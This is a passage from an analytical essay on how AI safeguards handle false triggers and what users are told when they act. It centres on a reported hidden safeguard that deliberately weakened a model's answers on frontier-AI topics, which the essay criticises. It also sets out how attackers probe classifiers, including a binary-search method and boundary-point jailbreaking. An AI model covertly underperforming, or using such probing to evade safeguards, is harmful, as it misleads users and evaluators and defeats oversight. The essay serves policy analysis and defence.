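A threshold that produces too many false triggers may be worth keeping if those triggers can be made to do less harm. The cases above suggest four ways to do this, which work best together.

**A second check** makes false triggers rarer. If two sensors each give a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, and their faults are independent, both do so on one flight in ten billion. But faults often share a cause, since ice can affect both sensors and a mechanic can make the same mistake on each. A second check also causes missed triggers. The repaired MCAS shuts off when its sensors disagree, so the aircraft loses that protection even if the high reading was correct. This is sensible for MCAS because a false trigger had proved so dangerous, but it might not be for a system whose false triggers are harmless.

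A milder intervention lowers $C_F$. In the invented example, the most easily triggered setting made sense only if a missed trigger was at least 23,750 times as bad as a refusal. If the system instead passes the request to a backup model that prevents the harm equally well, and the user loses only a twentieth as much as from a refusal, that figure falls to about 1,190.

A false trigger can be disruptive even when the safeguard only hands the request to another model. In Anthropic's tests of AutomationBench, which measures work on business tasks, Fable 5 got no credit for any task in which its safeguards intervened. It scored 17.1%, while the less capable Opus 5 scored 26.9%, and the interventions may explain part of that gap. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a false trigger ends the reply, which can stop an unattended agent.

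**A quick return to normal** limits how long the disturbance lasts. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a fallback until the user switches back. At a false trigger rate of 0.05% per exchange, a session of 200 exchanges contains 0.1 false triggers on average. But if the user never switches back, every exchange after the first false trigger also goes to the weaker model, so about 9.7 exchanges are affected on average. That is nearly 5% of the session, almost a hundred times the false trigger rate.

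Switching back immediately may not help, because the message that caused the fallback stays in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the message first, but that doesn't help if the cause is in a file or stored memory that the classifiers also scan. MCAS had a similar problem, since it returned control to the pilots after each activation while the bad sensor reading remained. A return to normal works only if the cause is gone or the trigger can exclude it.

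**Appeals and trusted access** help the people who hit false triggers most often. Users can report a wrong block to Anthropic, which uses the reports to improve its classifiers. This may help with later requests, but the blocked user still has to rephrase the question or accept the other model's answer, and may also have to pay for the blocked request. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifiers blocked before any output, but not for those that its cybersecurity classifiers blocked at that stage. It said this was because false positives were rarer in biology.

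Trusted access changes the base rate. If Anthropic vets a group of toxicologists, a toxicology question from them is much less likely to be malicious than the same question from an unknown account, so $p$ is lower and the same costs justify fewer interventions. Security teams and life scientists can apply through two verification programs for Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with looser safeguards in their field. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic recently expanded both programs. Anthropic is also adding signals of an account's trustworthiness to the safeguards for its Opus models, which could help people who never apply.

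Vetting shifts some of the risk to the accounts, because an attacker who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards. It also takes time and favors people who belong to an organization. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, so a student abroad with a harmless question about snake venom would have had to use the fallback.

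## Deciding what users are told

A user who triggers the intervention by mistake can rephrase the request, appeal or use another product, but only if they know it was triggered. Whether they know depends on what the developer discloses, even if the intervention rarely acts.

### Three kinds of disclosure

Developers can tell users that a mechanism exists, what triggers it, and that it has just acted. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so it did not even tell them the system existed. Most developers disclose more than that, and what they should disclose depends on who is asking.

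| | That it exists | What sets it off | That it has just acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | to decide whether to rely on the product | the topics, to see whether their work is affected | every time |
| Developers who build on the model | to plan for blocked requests | the topics | every time, in a form that software can read |
| Outside evaluators | to ask for a version without it | enough to see which tests it could affect | for every test question |
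| Regulators | to know what to inspect | the full rules and error rates, in confidence | totals |

Each disclosure also helps people who want to get around the mechanism. Disclosing that it exists helps them least, since a serious attacker will assume there is some filter. Disclosing the exact rule and threshold helps them most, because they can then write requests that stop just short of triggering it.

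If users are told whenever the trigger fires, an attacker learns from each attempt whether it fired. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a harmful request, ordered from the plainest to the most disguised, and wants the plainest one that gets through. With a notice, the attacker can try the middle version, discard half of the list and repeat, which takes ten attempts. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of each reply whether the mechanism intervened. If that judgment is right 60% of the time, the attacker needs about 130 replies at each step to be 99% sure, or 1,300 in all. Hiding the firings therefore slows probing considerably but doesn't prevent it.

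This kind of probing is a practical threat. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly adjusts a prompt based on whether a classifier flags it. The method can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay published the day after Claude Fable 5's release.

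### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic's June 9 launch post for Fable 5 covered only the classifiers with a visible fallback, and promised to inform users every time. Unlike the post, the model's system card (a 319-page safety document) also covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for machine learning.

In this area, users would get no notice and Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic replaced the passage two days later, though the essay quotes it in full. It named steering vectors and two other possible methods:

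- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding instructions.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that a developer can attach to the model or remove.

The hidden safeguard would have given users who set it off a deliberately weakened answer from Fable 5, whereas users who fall back to Opus 4.8 get that model's best answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, contrary to the original passage.

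Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so it could have affected some customers heavily. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened responses to at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share lower, but still far above 0.03%.

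Weakening one ability without disturbing others is also difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026, revised June 11) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. If any of these failures had remained in the product, users would have taken them for the model's ordinary mistakes.

Objections began within hours, and Goldman (2026) reported several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hold back people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its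 best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

Howard's complaint is about the restriction and would apply equally to a visible one. On June 10, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and apologized, but it kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, because it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips.

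How users are notified now depends on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's apps, users see which model handled the request. The API, which other companies' software uses, returns a reason when a request is blocked. Some other interfaces record an automatic switch between models as an event in the session.

Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the change on his weblog but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. In a note added on June 11 to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, an open-model researcher credits Anthropic with making the change quickly but says it doesn't fully repair the broken trust.

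### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained why it originally made the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives". In the same statement, Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

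The reasoning is partly sound. If users are told each time a trigger fires, the trigger needs a wider safety margin, which catches more harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it reversed its policy. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

But the number of false triggers measures only part of the harm. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes the problem from a small business's perspective. Ready runs a travel app and had trained some of its AI components himself, including one that reorders search results. He couldn't tell from the system card's examples whether this counted as frontier development. If Claude gave him a bad answer, he had no way to know whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

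Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives bad answers to 5% of harmless machine-learning questions by itself, and a hidden safeguard wrongly spoils another 1%. The safeguard then causes about one in six bad answers, but a developer who gets one can't tell whether the safeguard caused it. If a notice appeared whenever the safeguard acted, the developer would know immediately and could ask another model.

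The doubt also affects people whose requests never set off the trigger. Suppose a hidden safeguard triggers falsely on 100 out of a million requests, and each time the user loses an hour to fruitless work. A broader, visible safeguard triggers falsely on 2,000, but each time the user loses only five minutes, because they see the notice and move on.

| | Hidden | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| False triggers | 100 | 2,000 |
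| Time lost to them | 100 hours | 167 hours |
| Time lost to doubt, at one minute for each of 20,000 harmless requests about machine learning | 333 hours | none |
| Total | 433 hours | 167 hours |

If the hidden safeguard caused users no doubt, it would be better, as Anthropic originally argued. But it is worse if users lose more than 12 seconds per request to wondering and double-checking. There is some evidence that people did react this way. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes its author's conversations with many friends in AI safety research in the first day. Almost none could determine whether their work would set off the safeguard, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 as a result. These were one person's friends during a public dispute, so their reactions are weak evidence of how common the reaction was or how long it would have lasted.

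Anthropic could have avoided the doubt by not disclosing that the safeguard existed, but only until someone found out. Users would then have had reason to suspect hidden interventions in every other area too.

Secrecy also makes a trigger harder to correct. Users can't report false triggers they don't know about, and according to the same essay, such reports led to much of the past improvement in Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's staff could still have reviewed a sample of its logs, but the person who sent a request usually knows best whether it was harmless. The 0.03% figure was an estimate that counted correct triggers as well as false ones, and nobody outside the company could have checked it or noticed if the rate grew.

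It's also unclear why Anthropic hid only this safeguard. If hidden interventions are harder to evade, they should be most valuable against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic had chosen visible ones. The essay raises this question in a footnote without answering it. One possible answer is that a false trigger would do too much harm in those areas. If a model secretly held back when a security team asked it to look for flaws, the team might conclude that its software was safe. With a visible fallback, the team would at least know to check some other way. But this is a reason to avoid hidden safeguards in any field, including machine learning, where the only difference is that the stakes are usually lower.

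Hiding the safeguard also might not have stopped the intended targets. One reader of the essay argued that a foreign laboratory would learn the pattern within a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another replied that people who had never seen Fable 5's full ability might not recognize a weakened version of it. The hidden safeguard was in use too briefly to show whether it would have worked.

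### What evaluators can measure

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 questions. No safeguard acts on 900 of them, and the model gets 90% of those right. A hidden safeguard weakens its answers to the other 100, and it gets 40% of those right. Its total score is 85%. A slightly weaker model with no safeguard might get the same score, so neither the evaluator nor someone reading the score can tell the two apart.

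If the system records each time the intervention triggers, an evaluator can separate the responses it affected from the rest. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers did this with Fable 5's visible fallbacks. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The two scores on its overall index differed only slightly, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th.

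The higher GPQA score approximates what a user gets with the fallback switched on, and the lower one approximates what a developer gets without it. Neither shows what Fable 5 could do on the blocked questions. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, reported results separately by which model did the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The testers couldn't have separated these results if the safeguard had been hidden.

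Even when a safeguard is triggered visibly, the change can be easy to miss. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had responded. Their results also go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes its classifiers, and a version number for the safeguards would help with that.

A hidden safeguard can do more damage by misleading safety researchers than by distorting a ranking. The one in Fable 5 targeted the ability to speed up AI development, which outside evaluators want to measure because of its risks. An evaluator who used the public model without knowing about the safeguard would have underestimated that ability. The error would be serious if someone later stole the model or found a way to switch the safeguard off.

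Evaluators therefore need to know which version they are testing. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations lists the safeguard configuration among the things to describe, along with the tools the model could use and the effort allowed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 identifies the configuration used for each evaluation. Anthropic's outside testers can also get versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. This works for invited testers, but a university group with an ordinary account has to rely on the notices.

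### Announcing each firing but not the boundary

A developer can tell users every time a trigger fires and still keep its exact rules secret. The best argument for this policy is that it helps the developer detect probing. Someone who doesn't know the threshold has to find it by trial and error, and the developer can count the requests that set off the trigger. If the threshold were published, that person could design a request around it without the developer ever knowing.

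In the earlier example, the attacker needed ten attempts, about half of which would set off the trigger. A developer who reviewed every account with five firings in a day would have a fair chance of noticing these attempts. The attacker could spread them over several accounts, but that would take time and money. The review would also pick out toxicologists, so five firings should lead to a closer look, not a ban.

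Honest users lose little under this policy. If a weaker model answers their request, they need to know that this happened and roughly why, so that they can rephrase the question, appeal or go elsewhere, but they rarely need to know the threshold. Anthropic's biology safeguards work this way. A drug developer can see from Anthropic's published list of subjects that they shouldn't depend on the model.

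A list of topics will always leave some people unsure, as it did Ready. If users get a notice when the intervention triggers, they can find out by trying. Developers can also publish how well a trigger works without revealing its boundary, as Anthropic did for the cybersecurity classifier it added in July. Such figures are more useful alongside false-trigger rates for each subject.

The policy weakens security because an attacker can still learn from the notice whether each attempt triggered the intervention. Developers have to compensate with a wider safety margin, closer monitoring of accounts, or both. Delaying the notice would slow down probing, but it would leave honest users working with a weakened answer until the notice arrived.

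Not telling users when an intervention triggers is easier to defend if a classifier only flags conversations for later review, because evaluators are still testing the unaltered model. Users should know that such reviews happen, but notifying them of each flag would mostly help people who are trying to avoid detection.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2025. In early September it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month, users of GPT-4o, an older model that many people were attached to, noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Many complained that they had paid for one model and were getting another without notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained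 that the system switched models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

OpenAI had therefore disclosed the mechanism and the general kind of conversation that would trigger it before putting it into use, which is more than Anthropic did for its hidden safeguard in its launch post. But OpenAI told users about individual switches only when they asked, and users had to suspect a switch before they would ask. The advance announcement did not prevent complaints, probably because few users read company posts and many notice when the tone changes mid-conversation.

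The security argument for not telling users is also weaker here, because most people in distress aren't probing a classifier and OpenAI meant the second model to give them a better answer. A more plausible reason to leave out the notice is that it could feel like a judgment to someone who has just confided in a chatbot. Neutral wording that names the new model without labeling the user would reduce that risk.

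### Legal duties

According to Anthropic's September system card, the company's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The California law requires developers to release each new frontier model with a public report that includes any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use. The EU act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations.

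A safeguard that secretly weakens answers on some subjects is arguably a limitation that the provider must document, so leaving it out would be a legal risk. Both duties concern what a developer publishes or documents about a model in general, and neither requires the developer to tell a user when a safeguard has just acted.
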